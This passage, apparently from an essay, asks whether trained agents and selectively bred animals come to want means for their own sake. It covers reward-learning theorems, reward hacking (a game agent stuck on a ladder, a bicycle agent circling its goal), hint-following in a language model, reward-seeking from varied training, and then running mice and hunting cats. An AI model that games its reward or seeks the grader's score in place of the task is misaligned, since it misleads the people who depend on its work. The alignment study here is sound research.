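Kokotajlo thinks a few means are especially likely to become ends because they help with so many tasks. Learning things is often useful, so a system might develop curiosity. Resources are useful, so it might come to want them for their own sake. Repetitive situations are often traps, so it might develop something like boredom. One objection is that the goal the developers intended would also earn high reward, so training might just as well produce that goal. Kokotajlo has no decisive answer. He gave a 50% chance that proxies or generally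 useful means would feature prominently among the goals of a hypothetical AI system of 2027, and two colleagues gave 80% and 50%. He gave a 25% chance that the goals in the developers' written specification would. The categories can overlap, so the figures need not add up to 100%.

### When the reward scores a means

In the boxes experiment, a search over reward functions found that rewarding an agent for opening boxes helped it eat more. Engineers deliberately do the same when they use reward shaping, which rewards progress as well as success so that the learner gets feedback before it first succeeds. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that even a small reward for the means can lead to the worst possible result, and that a common way of learning reward functions from people produces such rewards automatically.

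Their example has a common state, an intermediate state and a goal state. From the common state, the action "move" takes the agent to the intermediate state with a small probability ε and otherwise leaves it where it is. From the intermediate state, "move" leads to the goal, and from the goal the agent always returns to the common state. The action "stay" keeps the agent in the common or intermediate state. The reward is 0 in the common state, −1 in the intermediate state and a large amount *M* in the goal state. The human wants the highest average reward per step.

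Let *M* be 100 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. It earns 99 over 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step, and no policy does better.

Now suppose the agent learns from a proxy reward that is correct everywhere except in the intermediate state, where it is 5 instead of −1. Moving on as intended gives a total proxy reward of 105 over 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, while staying in the intermediate state gives 5 per step. The agent that maximises the proxy therefore goes there and never leaves. By the human's measure, it averages −1 per step, the lowest average possible in this world. The proxy reward is twenty times larger at the goal than in the intermediate state, but the agent can't visit the goal often enough to make moving on the better choice. Any proxy reward above about 0.99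 in the intermediate state would have had the same effect.

The proxy mixes a state's reward with its value, a mistake Marklund and colleagues call conflation. Value here means how much reward, relative to the long-run average, the agent can expect if it starts in that state and acts optimally. The table gives the figures for this example, with values measured relative to the common state.

| State | True reward | Value | Proxy reward |
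|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 97.06 | 5 |
| Goal | 100 | 99.03 | 100 |

The intermediate state has a negative reward but nearly as much value as the goal, because the goal is one step away. A proxy r̂ conflates the reward *r* with the value *V*\* if, for some positive *c*, some constant *k* and some β above 0 and at most 1,

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*.$$

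The constants *c* and *k* let the proxy be rescaled or shifted up or down, neither of which changes which policy is best. The number β is the degree of conflation, from just above 0 for a slight mixture to 1 for a proxy that treats value entirely as reward. The proxy that gives 5 has a β of only about 0.06. Solving the equations for this world gives a danger point of about 0.02.

The first theorem generalises the example. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, every policy that maximises the proxy earns −1 if *M* is large enough and ε small enough. But a tiny error does not ruin every task. The world with *M* at 100 and ε at 0.01 tolerates a β just under 0.02, and if the agent could leave the common state in a single step, the proxy that gives a reward of 5 would do no harm, because cycling through the goal would earn 35 per step. Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions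 that make a task fragile: the agent cannot often return to the states that matter, and it can linger in a state that is valuable only as a step towards them.

Their second theorem shows how such proxies can arise. In a common method of reward learning, people compare short stretches of behaviour, and a program finds the reward function that best explains their choices. The method assumes that people judge each stretch by the sum of its rewards. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also consider where each stretch leaves the agent. When two one-step stretches begin in the same state, the starting rewards cancel, and the person's choice depends only on the values of the two end states. The program treats that difference in value as a difference in reward. With unlimited data, and comparisons that link all the states, it learns a reward function equal to the value function plus a constant,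 so β is 1.

In the example, the learned reward would be about 97 for the intermediate state and 99 for the goal. An agent that stayed put would collect 97 per step, compared with about 1.9 for one that cycled. The third theorem shows that rewards learned in this way produce the worst outcome in the three-state world under very mild conditions. With ε at 0.01, *M* only has to exceed about 1.01. The proof assumes that people judge future prospects perfectly, so the failure comes entirely from reading a preference for a means as a preference for an end. Longer comparisons would produce a mixture of reward and value, but even a mixture can be enough to cause the failure.

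Similar failures have occurred in practice. In the extended version, Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that played the arcade game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a learned reward function. To finish the level, it had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Hand-written rewards can cause similar failures. A program that learned to ride a bicycle earned reward for getting closer to its destination, and it learned to circle the destination. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder whose reward comes from choices between transcripts of human therapy. The AI would earn reward for getting a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, since this is a good early step, but once the patient was cured there would be no more such steps to reward.

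Some methods reward progress without this result. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 how to construct shaping rewards that leave the ranking of policies unchanged. In effect, the agent loses on leaving a state the extra reward it got for entering it, so going in circles gains nothing. Another method scores each action by how far it falls short of the best available one. By that measure, moving on from the intermediate state scores 0 and staying there scores −1.97 every time. But this second method works reliably only when the scores are exact, and Marklund and colleagues cite experiments in which agents that learned from approximate scores did poorly.

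An agent that maximises the faulty proxy is close to a textbook case of intrinsic desire for a means. It gives up repeated rewards of 100 and takes a penalty on every step to stay where it is. But the theorems assume that the agent maximises the proxy, and a trained network might not, for the same reasons it might not maximise any other reward. The boxes experiment is also only partly comparable, because its outer search counted meals and so discarded reward functions that made agents open boxes without eating. A reward function learned from human choices gets no such check unless developers also test the agents it produces against what people wanted.

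### How far the comparison with evolution holds

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, expect training to repeat what evolution did. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* points out that evolution gave people a separate desire for hot meals rather than a single overriding drive to have descendants. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies which train AI on hard problems will likewise favour systems that keep going when they hit an obstacle, and that persistence is useful even when it is aimed at slightly the wrong goal. In their view, the mismatch does little damage until the system is clever enough to satisfy its desires in ways that no longer serve the original purpose, as people did when they invented birth control. They add that none of this requires human-like feelings, noting that the chess computer Deep Blue did not play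 out of a passion for the game.

Alex Turner, Quintin Pope and Steven Byrnes, who also write about AI alignment, object that evolution and gradient descent act on different things. Evolution shaped reward systems and learning rules, and each brain then learned from experience, whereas gradient descent changes the policy directly. On this view, evolution built a reward system that responds to hot food, and people learned to seek hot food out, so the desire for hot meals is not an example of training that missed its target. The mismatch was between fitness and the reward system, and in an AI project the engineers choose the reward. The optimal reward framework gives this objection some support, since the search in the boxes experiment could help an agent only by changing what it found rewarding, while gradient descent can teach an agent to open boxes without making it want to open them.

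Defenders of the analogy can reply on the critics' own terms. Kokotajlo compares gradient descent with learning during a human lifetime, and evolution with a company's trials of different models and training methods. Even so, people don't end up wanting mainly to have their behaviour reinforced. They want a good reputation, success at work or a better world, presumably because pursuing those things often brought reward. If so, people came to want the means to reward for their own sake, even though reward acted directly on them. This version of the analogy is looser than it looks, though, because nobody has settled what in a person corresponds to the reward function, and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, asks whether anything does.

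The human case can also support a more hopeful conclusion. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes writes that human social instincts seem to prove that some reward functions produce agents that are not ruthless in pursuit of power. On this account, learning from reward can produce kindness as an intrinsic desire. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept that and still deny that developers know how to write such a reward function, and Byrnes calls for research into how to do it.

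Gradient descent can adjust every weight precisely, but only in response to what the network does in training, so it is no better than evolution at selecting between two goals that produce identical behaviour there. The critics have a stronger argument about correction. Developers who notice an unwanted drive can add training examples that penalise it, whereas natural selection has had only a few generations to respond to modern contraception. But developers can make this correction only if the drive affects the network's behaviour during testing.

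AI development also involves fairly literal selection. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes training loops that run many copies of a model, carry forward those whose actions earned reward, and drop the rest. After release, a customer may give the next job to whichever copy finished the last one. Some test environments use an automatic scorer that checks only whether the agent completed the task, so it rewards completion even when a person would have wanted the agent to stop.

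A closer mathematical link comes from Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. They treat a model's possible responses as a population and ask how the average level *T* of some trait changes when training makes some responses more likely and others less. If ω is the factor by which an update multiplies a response's probability, and *s* is the response's score on a trait that can be read from the response itself, then

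$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s).$$

This is the selection part of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait changes from one generation to the next. Suppose half of a model's answers follow a user's hint, and an update multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.2 and that of the others by 0.8. The covariance between following the hint and the multiplier is 0.1, so hint-following rises from 50% to 60%, which can happen even if the reward function makes no reference to hints.

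Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a suggested answer. Only correct answers earned reward. Each question had four options, so a suggestion that was right half the time was twice as accurate as a random guess, and following it was a useful means to a correct answer. When the suggestions in training were at least that accurate, the model went on to follow almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. This could easily be a habit rather than a desire, since the researchers did not test whether the model would seek out suggestions or give up anything to get one.

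Soubki and colleagues derive the equation from little more than the definition of an average, so it applies to any process that changes the proportions in a population. It shows that unrewarded traits can spread in both evolution and training, but it doesn't predict which traits will correlate with reward in a particular network, and a desire for the activity is only one candidate. The comparison with evolution therefore makes such desires plausible in trained networks but gives no estimate of how common they are.

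### Varied training and reward-seeking

The variety of the training tasks may affect which desires prevail. *Physics of RL* hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Reward-seeking means acting to obtain a high score from whatever does the grading, whatever the task. This hypothesis still needs testing. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) develops a framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more or less common during reinforcement learning. It proposes such measurements as a shared basis for testing arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

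A simplified calculation shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose that each environment has its own specialised motive, such as a desire to win at chess, and that a general desire for reward starts out a thousand times weaker. Each update adds 1% to the strength of every motive that would have earned the reward. After 1,000 updates in a single environment, both motives have grown by the same factor, so the specialised one is still a thousand times stronger. If the same 1,000 updates are spread evenly over ten environments, each specialised motive gets only 100 of them and becomes about 2.7 times stronger. The general motive gets all 1,000 and grows about 21,000-fold, which makes it nearly eight times as strong as each specialised motive. *Physics of RL* reports a similar trade-off in a more detailed toy model, in which enough variety could make reward-seeking dominant however rare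 it was at the start.

The result depends on gains in one environment carrying over to the others. If they don't, the general motive also gets only 100 updates in each environment and loses its advantage. Another general motive, besides reward-seeking, is a desire to do what the user asked. It would spread in the same way wherever the grader rewards exactly that, and would be at a disadvantage only where the grader rewards something else. A reader's comment on *Physics of RL* suggests rewarding responses for staying on task as well as for their results. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. The evidence from real models is mixed so far. Apollo Research and OpenAI measured an increase in reward-seeking in one model, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, failed to reproduce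 it in the open model Olmo 3.

If the hypothesis is right, a system is most likely to develop a desire for a particular activity when it is trained on that activity and little else. A system trained on thousands of different tasks is less likely to want any one of them for its own sake, and more likely to want something they have in common.

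## Breeding experiments: animals selected for a single activity

Unlike the search in the boxes experiment, breeding can improve an animal's abilities as well as change what it finds rewarding. If a breeder keeps choosing the mice that run farthest, their descendants might develop stronger hearts and muscles, or might want to run more.

The High Runner experiment comes closest to directly testing which happens. *Large changes in detected selection signatures after a selection limit in mice* describes how it began in 1993 with 112 male and 112 female mice from a genetically varied laboratory stock. After two generations of random mating, the researchers set up eight lines and picked four at random to be High Runner lines. Each mouse gets a wheel for six days when it is six to eight weeks old. In the High Runner lines, the male and female in each of ten families that turn the wheel most on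 days 5 and 6 become the next parents. In the four control lines, the researchers choose parents without regard to running. Rhodes, Gammie and Garland (2005), in *Neurobiology of Mice Selected for High Voluntary Wheel-running Activity*, explain that the researchers ignore the earlier days because a mouse might then be responding mainly to a new object.

The mice always have food and water, whether or not they run. The best runners are chosen to breed, but the mice could not know that.

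High Runner mice ran 75% more revolutions a day than controls by generation 10, and about 2.7 times as many by generation 16. Whitehead, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) report in *Selective Breeding for Voluntary Wheel-Running Behavior in Mice* that the difference levelled off at about threefold somewhere between generations 17 and 27 and has stayed there since, with the lines now past 100 generations.

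Ordinary rodents already like running. They learn to press levers for access to a wheel, and running can reinforce their behaviour more strongly than tasty food, according to *Medial nucleus accumbens dopamine receptors modulate motivation for wheel running*. *A red nucleus–VTA glutamate pathway underlies exercise reward* reports that they also run more after a forced break. Unselected rodents therefore show at least two of the five signs of intrinsic desire (rebound and working for access), so the experiment can show whether selection strengthens such a desire, but not whether it can create one from nothing.

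High Runner mice run farther than controls mainly because they run faster. On video, selected females ran at about 41 revolutions a minute, compared with 20 for controls. They ran in shorter bursts and paused for under three seconds, while controls paused for more than seven. Rhodes and colleagues considered whether the mice had gained the ability to run farther or the motivation to. If ability had been the limit, selection should have greatly increased the maximum rate at which the mice can use oxygen. One early study found it 6% higher after adjusting for body mass, and three later ones found no statistically significant difference. A 6% gain can't explain running 2.7 times as far, so Rhodes and colleagues looked for the main change in the brain.

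### Signs of a stronger desire to run

Some of the most direct behavioural evidence comes from mice with locked wheels. In *Behaviour of house mice artificially selected*, Koteja, Garland and colleagues (1999) let 159 mice from generation 13 run for six days, then locked half the wheels. About a month later, they watched each mouse for 15 minutes at night and recorded what it was doing every ten seconds. Selected females were climbing in their locked wheels in 32% of these observations, against 11% for control females. According to Rhodes and colleagues, the mice were apparently trying to run. If so, they seem to have kept trying after a month in which the wheels never turned. However, the difference between selected and control males was small enough to be due to chance, and Koteja and colleagues made so many comparisons that they call their results exploratory.

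The selected mice might also just be restless, though the evidence is mixed. In the locked-wheel study, they spent no more time than controls moving around their cages. But when another study used light beams to measure how far females moved in cages without wheels, the selected ones were 3.9 times as active as controls. In a three-minute test in an unfamiliar arena, the two groups didn't differ. Breeding seems to have made the mice move more vigorously in familiar surroundings, which may explain some of their wheel running.

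In a second experiment, researchers let the mice run freely for six days, then shut half of them out of their wheels. Five hours later, when mice usually run hardest, they killed all the animals and counted the brain cells containing c-Fos, a protein that many neurons make after stimulation. UW–Madison's *Brain study shows some animals crave exercise* (2003) reports that the blocked mice had more activity in 16 of 25 brain regions, although the researchers had expected more in the runners. In several regions associated with reward and motivation, either blocked High Runner mice had more active cells than blocked controls, or the count in blocked mice rose with the distance they had run the day before. Activity in those regions was unrelated to distance among the mice that were free to run, so running itself doesn't explain these results.

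The researchers compared this pattern to drug craving. It could also reflect frustration or a broken routine, either of which might affect a mouse more if it usually runs farther. Part of the sensory cortex, which nobody had linked to motivation, showed the same pattern. The experiment couldn't test for rebound because it ended with the animals' deaths.

Drugs that act on dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in both motivation and movement, affect High Runner mice and controls differently. Ritalin, cocaine and a third drug, which all keep released dopamine active for longer, made High Runner mice run much more slowly, while controls ran as much as before or more. High Runner mice also needed a higher dose of a dopamine-like drug before they ran less. But the two groups responded alike to drugs that block opioids. On one theory, dopamine governs how much an animal wants a reward, and opioids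 govern how much it likes the reward when it gets it. Rhodes and colleagues suggest that all the mice may enjoy running equally, but that the High Runners want it more. That would still count as a stronger desire in the sense used here. The drug results support this suggestion only weakly, because a change in how dopamine controls movement could also produce them.

The change in the reward system did not make the mice keener on every reward. *Conditioned Place Preference for Cocaine and Methylphenidate in Female Mice* (Schmill, Cadney and colleagues, 2021) tested whether mice came to prefer a place where they had received cocaine or methylphenidate, the drug in Ritalin. Both groups did, with no statistical difference between them.

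Thompson, Kolb and Garland, in *High-runner mice have reduced incentive salience for a sweet-taste reward*, came closer to testing how much the mice value running. They offered females sweetened water alongside a wheel. With each of three commercial sweetener blends, High Runner mice increased their drinking less than controls did. Mice without wheels showed no such difference, which suggests that running competes more strongly with a sweet taste in the selected lines. This is the closest result here to a preference for the activity over its payoff, although sweet water was never a reward for running. The interpretation is also uncertain because the groups did not differ with pure saccharin, none of the artificial sweeteners reduced running in either group, and the mice without wheels were bred more than 20 generations after the rest.

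### When a short run is not worth a lever press

In a pilot study that Belke and Garland describe in *A Brief Opportunity to Run Does Not Function as a Reinforcer* (2007), 13 of 16 control mice readily learned to press a lever that released the wheel for 60 seconds, but only about 3 of 15 High Runner mice did. This is the opposite of what we would expect if High Runner mice wanted to run more than other mice, because they should then work harder for the chance.

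In the main experiment, each lever press earned a mouse a run of a fixed length, up to 20 runs per session. The table shows how many mice earned all 20 runs in the last session at each length.

| Length of each run | Control mice | Selected mice |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 15 of 16 | 12 of 15 |
| 90 seconds, afterwards | 15 of 16 | 2 of 15 |

The selected mice had clearly learned what the lever did, since most of them used it to get half-hour runs. When the runs went back to 90 seconds, the mice earned an average of about 14 runs in the first session and between 6 and 9 in each of the last five. They seem to have learned that a 90-second run wasn't worth the effort.

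Belke and Garland's main explanation is that the breeders had counted revolutions over whole days. Selection may have made long runs more valuable to the mice at the expense of short ones. They express this with an equation from the psychologist Peter Killeen, in which *v* is the value of a reward that lasts for a time *d*:

$$v = c\,(1 - e^{-\lambda d})$$

The constant *c* is the reward's maximum value, and λ sets how quickly the value approaches that maximum as the run gets longer. Suppose control mice have a *c* of 1 and a λ of 1 per minute, while selected mice have a *c* of 3 and a λ of 0.05 per minute. A 90-second run is then worth 0.78 to a control mouse and 0.22 to a selected mouse, while a 30-minute run is worth 1.00 to the control mouse and 2.33 to the selected one. If a mouse presses only for rewards worth at least 0.5, the selected mouse will not press for the short run, even though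 it values the long run more than twice as highly as the control mouse does.

This would reconcile the lever results with a stronger desire to run, but it also predicts that selected mice should be especially eager for half-hour runs, and they weren't. Among the mice that finished the session, selected mice typically waited about three minutes after one run before pressing for the next, while controls waited about 37 seconds. Both groups turned the wheel roughly 6,000 times over ten hours of running, although selected mice usually run more than controls. Fatigue is unlikely to explain the longer waits, because High Runner mice with free access to a wheel pause for less time than controls do. Belke and Garland accept that running may have been a more effective reward for controls than for selected mice at both run lengths.

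Belke and Garland offer two other possible explanations. High Runner mice may need time to reach the speed they prefer, or breeding may have increased how much they must run before it feels rewarding, as one theory proposes for rewards in children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The procedure also differed between conditions, since sessions with short runs were held daily and ended after an hour, while sessions with long runs were held every four days and had no time limit. Belke and Garland doubt that the limit mattered much, because several selected mice earned all 20 short runs within the hour when they first returned to short runs.

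Short runs can't be the whole explanation, because the same mice had half an hour of free wheel access each night before the lever experiment, and the selected ones ran more than twice as far as controls. Their lead vanished when they had to earn each half hour. This may be because every High Runner mouse had a wheel attached to its cage, so none had ever needed to work for one in order to become a parent. Selection acted on how hard a mouse ran when it had a wheel, and not directly on what it would do to get one. The High Runner lines may therefore have evolved a stronger tendency to keep running but not to seek out running, which would be only part of what the five signs describe.

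### Running by choice and running under compulsion

For comparison, a rat breeding programme that began in 1996, according to *Brain Activation Patterns at Exhaustion in Rats*, selected for how far an untrained rat could run on a treadmill before exhaustion. In a later version of the test, described in *Physical activity in adulthood*, the belt slopes upwards at 15 degrees, starts at 10 metres a minute and speeds up by 1 metre a minute every two minutes. The breeders mated the best runners with each other to make a high-capacity line and the worst to make a low-capacity line.

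The high- and low-capacity rat lines came to differ much more in treadmill capacity than in voluntary running. *The behaviour–performance continuum* reports a 317% difference in capacity after ten generations. In generations 23 to 27, rats averaged 2,164 metres in the high line and 302 in the low line. When they could choose how much to run on a wheel, high-capacity rats ran only 33% farther a day than low-capacity rats. In the High Runner mice, by contrast, voluntary running increased greatly, while capacity at first changed little.

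These figures aren't directly comparable. The rat figures compare a line bred upwards with one bred downwards, which overstates the effect of selection in either direction alone, while the mouse figures compare selected animals with unselected ones. Maximum oxygen use can also vary much less than the distance an animal covers before it gives up. Still, the contrast is roughly what we would expect if selection changes whichever traits cause the differences in score.

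Suppose a mouse runs as far as it wants to or as far as it can, whichever is less. If the mice in a litter want to run between 3 and 7 kilometres a night, and can all run at least 10, the one that runs farthest is always the one that wants to run most. Breeding from it strengthens the desire to run without increasing the capacity. On a treadmill that forces every mouse to its limit, the one that runs farthest is the one with the greatest capacity, regardless of how much it wants to run.

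The model also predicts that capacity will start to matter once the mice want to run 10 kilometres, and something like this seems to have happened. Whitehead and colleagues report that High Runner mice now have greater endurance and higher maximum oxygen use than controls, along with larger hearts and altered muscles and tendons. Thompson and colleagues add that these mice, unlike controls, sometimes run at speeds that may tax their aerobic capacity.

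In practice, tests rarely separate desire from ability completely. A treadmill test to exhaustion partly measures reluctance to give up, and a fitter rat may choose to run farther simply because it finds running easier. The 33% difference in voluntary running therefore doesn't show that the rats' desires changed. Bank voles, small wild rodents that researchers in Poland have bred for several different traits, provide an intermediate case. *Experimental Evolution on a Wild Mammal Species* describes one set of lines bred from the voles that reach the highest rate of oxygen use during a 17-minute swim. Since nothing forces a vole to swim hard, its score depends on both effort and ability. Górska, Kotlík and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond the laboratory* that these voles became both more capable of exercise and more inclined to do it.

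So selection does seem able to act on motivation when the test lets animals choose how much effort to make. But the motivation that evolves can be narrow. In an older experiment that Rhodes and colleagues cite, breeders selected mice for how much they moved about in an unfamiliar arena. Although that movement was also voluntary, the descendants ran no more than usual on wheels.

### Animals bred to hunt, herd or fight

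Selecting for one activity can evidently strengthen another that nobody was measuring. High Runner mice also attack crickets more than controls do, but they apparently don't differ in how males fight each other or how mothers defend their pups. That agrees with evidence that hunting has its own brain circuits. Dopamine plays a part in running and predatory attack, so one change in the brain may have increased both. Some other behaviours seem to share genes with running. High Runner mice build smaller nests, and mice that other researchers bred to build small nests ran more on wheels.

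Researchers bred another set of the Polish vole lines for hunting itself. In each generation, they gave voles ten minutes with a live cricket and ranked them by how quickly they caught it. Bank voles eat mostly plants, and only about 20% of those in unselected lines attacked. After 13 generations of selection, about 70% did, according to *Killing behaviors in rodents* (d'Isa, Bebas and colleagues, 2026). All four selected lines changed in the same way. Górska and colleagues report a wider gap, with about 85% of selected voles and 15% of controls catching crickets.

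The voles had never met a cricket before their test, so they couldn't have acquired a desire to hunt crickets by being fed for catching them. Their hunting could still come from an inborn desire to hunt, an inborn reflex to seize small moving things, or a loss of fear. A quick catch would also count the same whether the vole wanted to chase or to eat. To separate these two motives, researchers would have to test whether selected voles work for a cricket when full, or keep catching crickets they can't eat.

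Dogs are the most familiar animals bred for an activity, whether herding, pointing, guarding or fighting, but their behaviour is harder to interpret than that of the mice. Their breeders kept no randomly mated control lines and often judged dogs they had already trained. A sheepdog usually grows up around sheep and earns praise for working them, so its eagerness could come from its ancestry, from years of reward or from a wish to please its handler. A guard dog may attack strangers because it fears them. Someone breeding dogs to fight would favour animals that carry on when injured, but these dogs could have a high tolerance of pain rather than a desire to fight. A fair test would be to raise puppies of several breeds in the same way, away from livestock, and see which would work for a chance to herd when nobody rewarded them for herding.

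Mice bred for aggression allow better comparisons, because the breeders also kept low-aggression lines. *An integrated analysis of genes and functional pathways for aggression* describes three such programmes. In Turku, Finland, where the psychologist Kirsti Lagerspetz did early work of this kind, the breeders selected males for aggression towards a non-aggressive male. In Groningen, in the Netherlands, they selected for how quickly a male attacked an intruder. In North Carolina, according to *Genomic mapping of social behavior traits in a F2 cross*, they selected only for how many times a male living alone attacked a group-housed male in ten minutes.

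Nothing forced these males to attack, so selection could have acted on a desire to fight. It could equally have acted on fear, defence of territory or general excitability, and the aggressive North Carolina mice react more strongly than usual to stimulation. The males also lived alone, so the breeders may have selected mice that respond badly to isolation. Experience matters too. *Altered Expression of Genes Associated with Major Neurotransmitter Systems* reports that some males that win fights every day for 20 days go on attacking opponents that have submitted. In all three programmes, the experimenters supplied the opponent, just as the High Runner breeders supplied the wheel, so a male could score highly by attacking any mouse put in front of him without being inclined to look for one.

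## Behavioural and brain studies of predators that hunt when fed

The voles bred to catch crickets may have wanted the chase itself or only the meal. Researchers can tell these motives apart by feeding a predator before it meets its prey, or by giving it food and live prey at the same time.

According to WikiVet's *Feline Predatory Behaviour*, Adamec (1976) presented a live rat to cats that were eating from a bowl. The cats stopped eating, killed the rat, carried the body close to the food and went back to their meal. They showed almost no interest in eating the rat.

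The cats were in the middle of a meal, so they presumably still wanted the food. But leaving the bowl only briefly delayed their meal, since the food would still be there afterwards and the rat might not. A cat that cared only about food could also have killed the rat, to get two meals. Carrying the body to the feeding place fits that explanation, but the cats' indifference to the dead rat fits it less well, although they may just have preferred what was in the bowl.

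Hunger still affects how cats hunt. According to WikiVet, hungry cats in experiments by Biben (1979) went after larger and more dangerous prey and killed it faster, while full cats toyed with their prey for longer. Hunger did not seem to affect how often the cats hunted. We would expect roughly this of an animal that wants both to hunt and to eat. It will go after a mouse just because it wants to hunt, but it may also need to be hungry before it will risk being bitten by a large rat.

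When cats toy with prey, fear may be a better explanation than enjoyment of the hunt. International Cat Care, a charity, cites research in which cats that were more afraid of injury "played" more before they killed. It also reports that hungrier cats play harder and longer with toys, particularly toys that resemble prey. Hunger therefore seems to strengthen hunting behaviour even when there is nothing to eat.

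The ethologist Paul Leyhausen argued that stalking, catching, killing and eating each have a separate motive. In *On Aggression*, Konrad Lorenz recounts how Leyhausen gave cats one mouse after another. The cats soon stopped eating the mice but kept killing them. Later they stopped killing them but still caught them. In the end they only stalked, choosing mice at the far side of the room and ignoring those that crawled over their paws.

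Stalking lasted longest of the steps in the hunt, even though it is the furthest from the meal. If the cats had stalked only to eat, they should have lost interest once they were full. Tiredness could produce a similar order, because catching and killing take more effort than watching, but a tired cat should prefer the mouse on its paws to the one across the room.

Surplus killing, in which predators kill far more than they eat, looks like even stronger evidence. Hans Kruuk described several cases in *Surplus Killing by Carnivores* (1972). On one dark night in the Serengeti, spotted hyenas killed 82 Thomson's gazelles, badly injured 27 more and left most of the bodies uneaten. Foxes did much the same in a colony of nesting gulls. In both cases the prey did not flee as they normally would. Kruuk concluded that a full stomach does not stop a carnivore from catching and killing animals within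 easy reach, but probably does stop it from searching for them.

Surplus killing is weaker evidence of a desire to kill than the number of dead prey suggests. Surviving prey normally flee after the first kill, leaving the predator nothing to attack. When they stay, each one can trigger another attack, so a fixed response to nearby prey would produce as many kills as a strong desire to kill. The behaviour of Leyhausen's cats is harder to explain this way because they passed over the nearest mice.

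### Why a solitary hunter should start before it is hungry

Cats hunt alone, and according to International Cat Care, fewer than half of their attempts succeed. If a cat catches something on 40% of attempts and needs eight mice a day, it has to make an average of 20 attempts a day, so it can't wait until its stomach is empty before each one.

Waiting also leaves less room for bad luck. Suppose each attempt independently has a 60% chance of failing. If a cat starts when it has the strength for only five more attempts, the chance that all five fail is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If it starts early enough to make ten, the chance that all ten fail is about 0.6%. Over a year of daily hunting, the late starter would go without food on about 28 days and the early starter on about two. Unlike a lion, which can sometimes eat what another lion has killed, a solitary cat depends on its own kills.

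Prey also turns up when a cat isn't hungry, and a cat that ignores a mouse because it has just eaten may not see another when it is hungry again. Killing the mouse takes a full cat little effort and involves little risk, and the cat can eat it later if nothing else takes it first. But a large rat might bite, which may be why Biben's full cats were less willing to attack bigger prey.

This argument explains why hunting should not depend on hunger, but not what should trigger it instead. Selection could have produced a reflex to pounce on small moving things, or made hunger begin earlier. But a reflex would not get a cat to the places where mice live, and a drive to hunt, unlike an ordinary expectation of food, would persist through the runs of failed hunts that are common at a 40% success rate.

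Leyhausen's results also fit how often wild cats perform each step of a hunt. A wild cat has to stalk more often than it catches anything, so if each step has its own motive, we would expect the motive for stalking to take longest to wear out.

### What food and play do to hunting by pet cats

Cecchetti, Crowley and colleagues (2021) at the University of Exeter ran a trial with 355 pet cats in 219 homes in south-west England. Owners recorded the prey their cats brought home before and after a change in the cats' routine, and the researchers compared the results with those from homes that changed nothing. Cats that switched to a grain-free food with a high meat content brought home 36% less prey, and cats whose owners played with them for five to ten minutes a day brought home 25% less. Cats that had to get their food out of a puzzle feeder brought home 33% more.

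The effect of the meatier food suggests that some of the hunting was for nutrition. The cats had plenty to eat, but their usual food may have lacked something that prey contains. Cats on the new food still brought home nearly two-thirds as much prey as expected, so they may have had another motive as well, or they may still have been missing some nutrient.

Play is more informative about a drive separate from hunger because it gives the cat no food. If chasing a feather on a string reduces hunting, play may give the cat some of what it gets from a hunt. Play may also tire the cat, or keep it indoors when it would have been outside. The trial can't separate these explanations, and its results for play may not hold for every cat. *What the Cat Dragged in* (2025) cites another study in which play was associated with more predation, and suggests that play may reduce the desire to hunt in some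 cats but improve the hunting skills of others. It also cautions that cats don't bring home everything they catch.

### Switching hunting on

Roberts and Kiess (1964), in *Motivational Properties of Hypothalamic Aggression in Cats*, passed a weak electric current into the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that helps control hunger, at points where the current made cats attack rats. During stimulation, the cats learned their way through a Y-shaped maze to reach a rat they could attack. A biting reflex can't explain this, because the cats had to learn the route before they got near the rat. The current seems to have made them want the rat, but it may also have made them want to eat, since current from an electrode excites many kinds of cells at once.

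Researchers can now target neurons more precisely with optogenetics. A virus carries the gene for a light-sensitive protein into one type of neuron, and laser light delivered through a thin optical fibre then switches those neurons on or off. *Neurocircuitry of Predatory Hunting* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reviews such studies on four regions of the mouse brain, all of which connect to the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region that helps organise hunting, fleeing and freezing.

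In the central amygdala, one set of connections controls pursuit and another the killing bite. Activating neurons there makes mice attack insects and artificial prey. In the lateral hypothalamus, which researchers have long regarded as a feeding centre, activating neurons that release GABA (a chemical that inhibits other neurons) also drives attacks. Neurons in the medial preoptic area make mice chase and grab moving objects. A fourth region involved in hunting is the zona incerta, a thin layer of tissue below the thalamus.

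In the first three regions, stimulation produced hunting only when prey or something like it was present, according to *Pretectal neurons control hunting behaviour*. The neurons therefore seem to strengthen a mouse's response to prey instead of directly driving its legs and jaws. In the medial preoptic experiments, the target also had to be where both eyes could see it.

The clearest case of killing without eating comes from the medial preoptic area. When researchers activated its connection to the periaqueductal grey, mice killed crickets and left them uneaten. Zhao and colleagues conclude that hunger doesn't drive this circuit and that the killing may be an extension of investigating things. The clearest evidence that mice sought the stimulation comes from the other three regions, where the mice would act to turn on the laser themselves. Those regions also affect eating, so neither result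 alone is enough to show a desire to kill.

### The zona incerta experiments

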